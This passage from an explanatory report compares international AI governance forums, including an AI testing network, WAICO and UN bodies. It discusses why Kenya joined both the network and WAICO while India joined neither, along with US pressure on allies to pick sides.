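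The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does work closer to the Network's. Its 40 members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, and its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. In its first report, presented in Geneva, the panel attributed the gap between countries to differences in their ability to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to it. The chairs chose not to recommend policies, because they thought that would politicise the panel's evidence.

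A panel like this could partly address the legitimacy problem. If it reviewed the Network's test results along with other research, governments outside the Network would get an assessment from experts the ten members had not chosen. But the panel cannot make up for tests that nobody has run, and its remit lasts three years.

### What each forum offers

| Forum | Who can take part | What a poorer country gets | Tests models |
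|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Ten members, with no published way to join | Practice in joint tests and a say in the methods | Yes |
| WAICO | Any state | Training, technology and business partners, if the plans go ahead | No tests announced |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | A voice in the political debate | No |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, who publish their report | An independent review of the evidence | No |

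Suppose a regulator in Ethiopia wanted to know whether a chatbot gave dangerous advice in Amharic. It would not get the answer from the Network, WAICO, the UN panel or the Global Dialogue. The Network's members have the right methods for testing this, and the regulator could use the public ones, but it would need engineers and Amharic speakers. WAICO's training might help it find the engineers. The UN panel could tell it how serious such failures had been elsewhere, and its government could ask richer countries at the Global Dialogue to pay for the testing.

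The forums therefore serve different purposes more than they compete. Ethiopia's reasons for joining WAICO fit this reading. In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), the country's technology ministry speaks of its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, and does not complain about being left out of a Western group.

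### Kenya joined both and India joined neither

Kenya signed the WAICO agreement on the first day, so it belongs to both the Network and the Chinese-led organisation. ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body* also lists Kenya among the African members. No other member of the Network is on SESEC's list.

Kenya also belongs to the UN-supported network of AI centres. According to JKUAT, the professor who signed for Kenya did so partly on behalf of Philip Thigo's office. That office may have trouble keeping up with so many groups, but joining them all makes sense for a country that wants training, technology and a say in testing, because no single group offers all three.

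The US may make this harder. By August 2026 the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed its statement on AI opportunities. *The US government wants allies to pick a side in the AI race* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that the draft tells countries they cannot join both Pax Silica, the American-led pact on AI supply chains, and China's rival framework. The draft warns that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post adds that the letter does not mention China by name, and that Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. As of August, it was unclear when or whether the department would send the letter.

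The letter is about Pax Silica, not the Network, and there is no public sign that Washington has asked Kenya to choose. But six of Pax Silica's seven founders are members of the Network, and the US government now describes its work in the Network as partly a way to counter authoritarian influence. If it applied the same rule to the Network, Kenya, the only developing country in the group, would be the first to face it. Less drastically, other members might become slower to share sensitive methods with Kenya.

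India belongs to neither the network nor China's global AI body. In 2025, Indian officials were open to endorsing China's proposal in a summit declaration but did not want to join, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body*. India was not among the 29 countries that signed in Shanghai a year later. Commentators cite its tensions with China and its growing technology ties with the US as reasons. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, warns that India risks isolation, since many of its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies signed, including Brazil, Russia, South Africa and Indonesia.

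Relations with China and the US, and the offer of training, probably explain which countries join WAICO better than resentment at being left out of the Network does. Kenya joined WAICO even though it is in the Network, while India, which was left out, has not joined. About 158 UN member states have no seat in the Network, even through the EU, and fewer than a quarter of them have joined WAICO.

This weakens the argument from legitimacy but does not refute it. The argument concerns whether countries will support rules that do not exist yet, and joining WAICO is only an indirect sign of that. A better test will come if governments try to negotiate such rules and ask countries outside the Network to rely on its evidence. India's position would then matter a great deal. It has considerable bargaining power with both organizations because its membership would raise the Network's share of the world's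 population from 14% to 32%, or WAICO's from about 40% to 58%.
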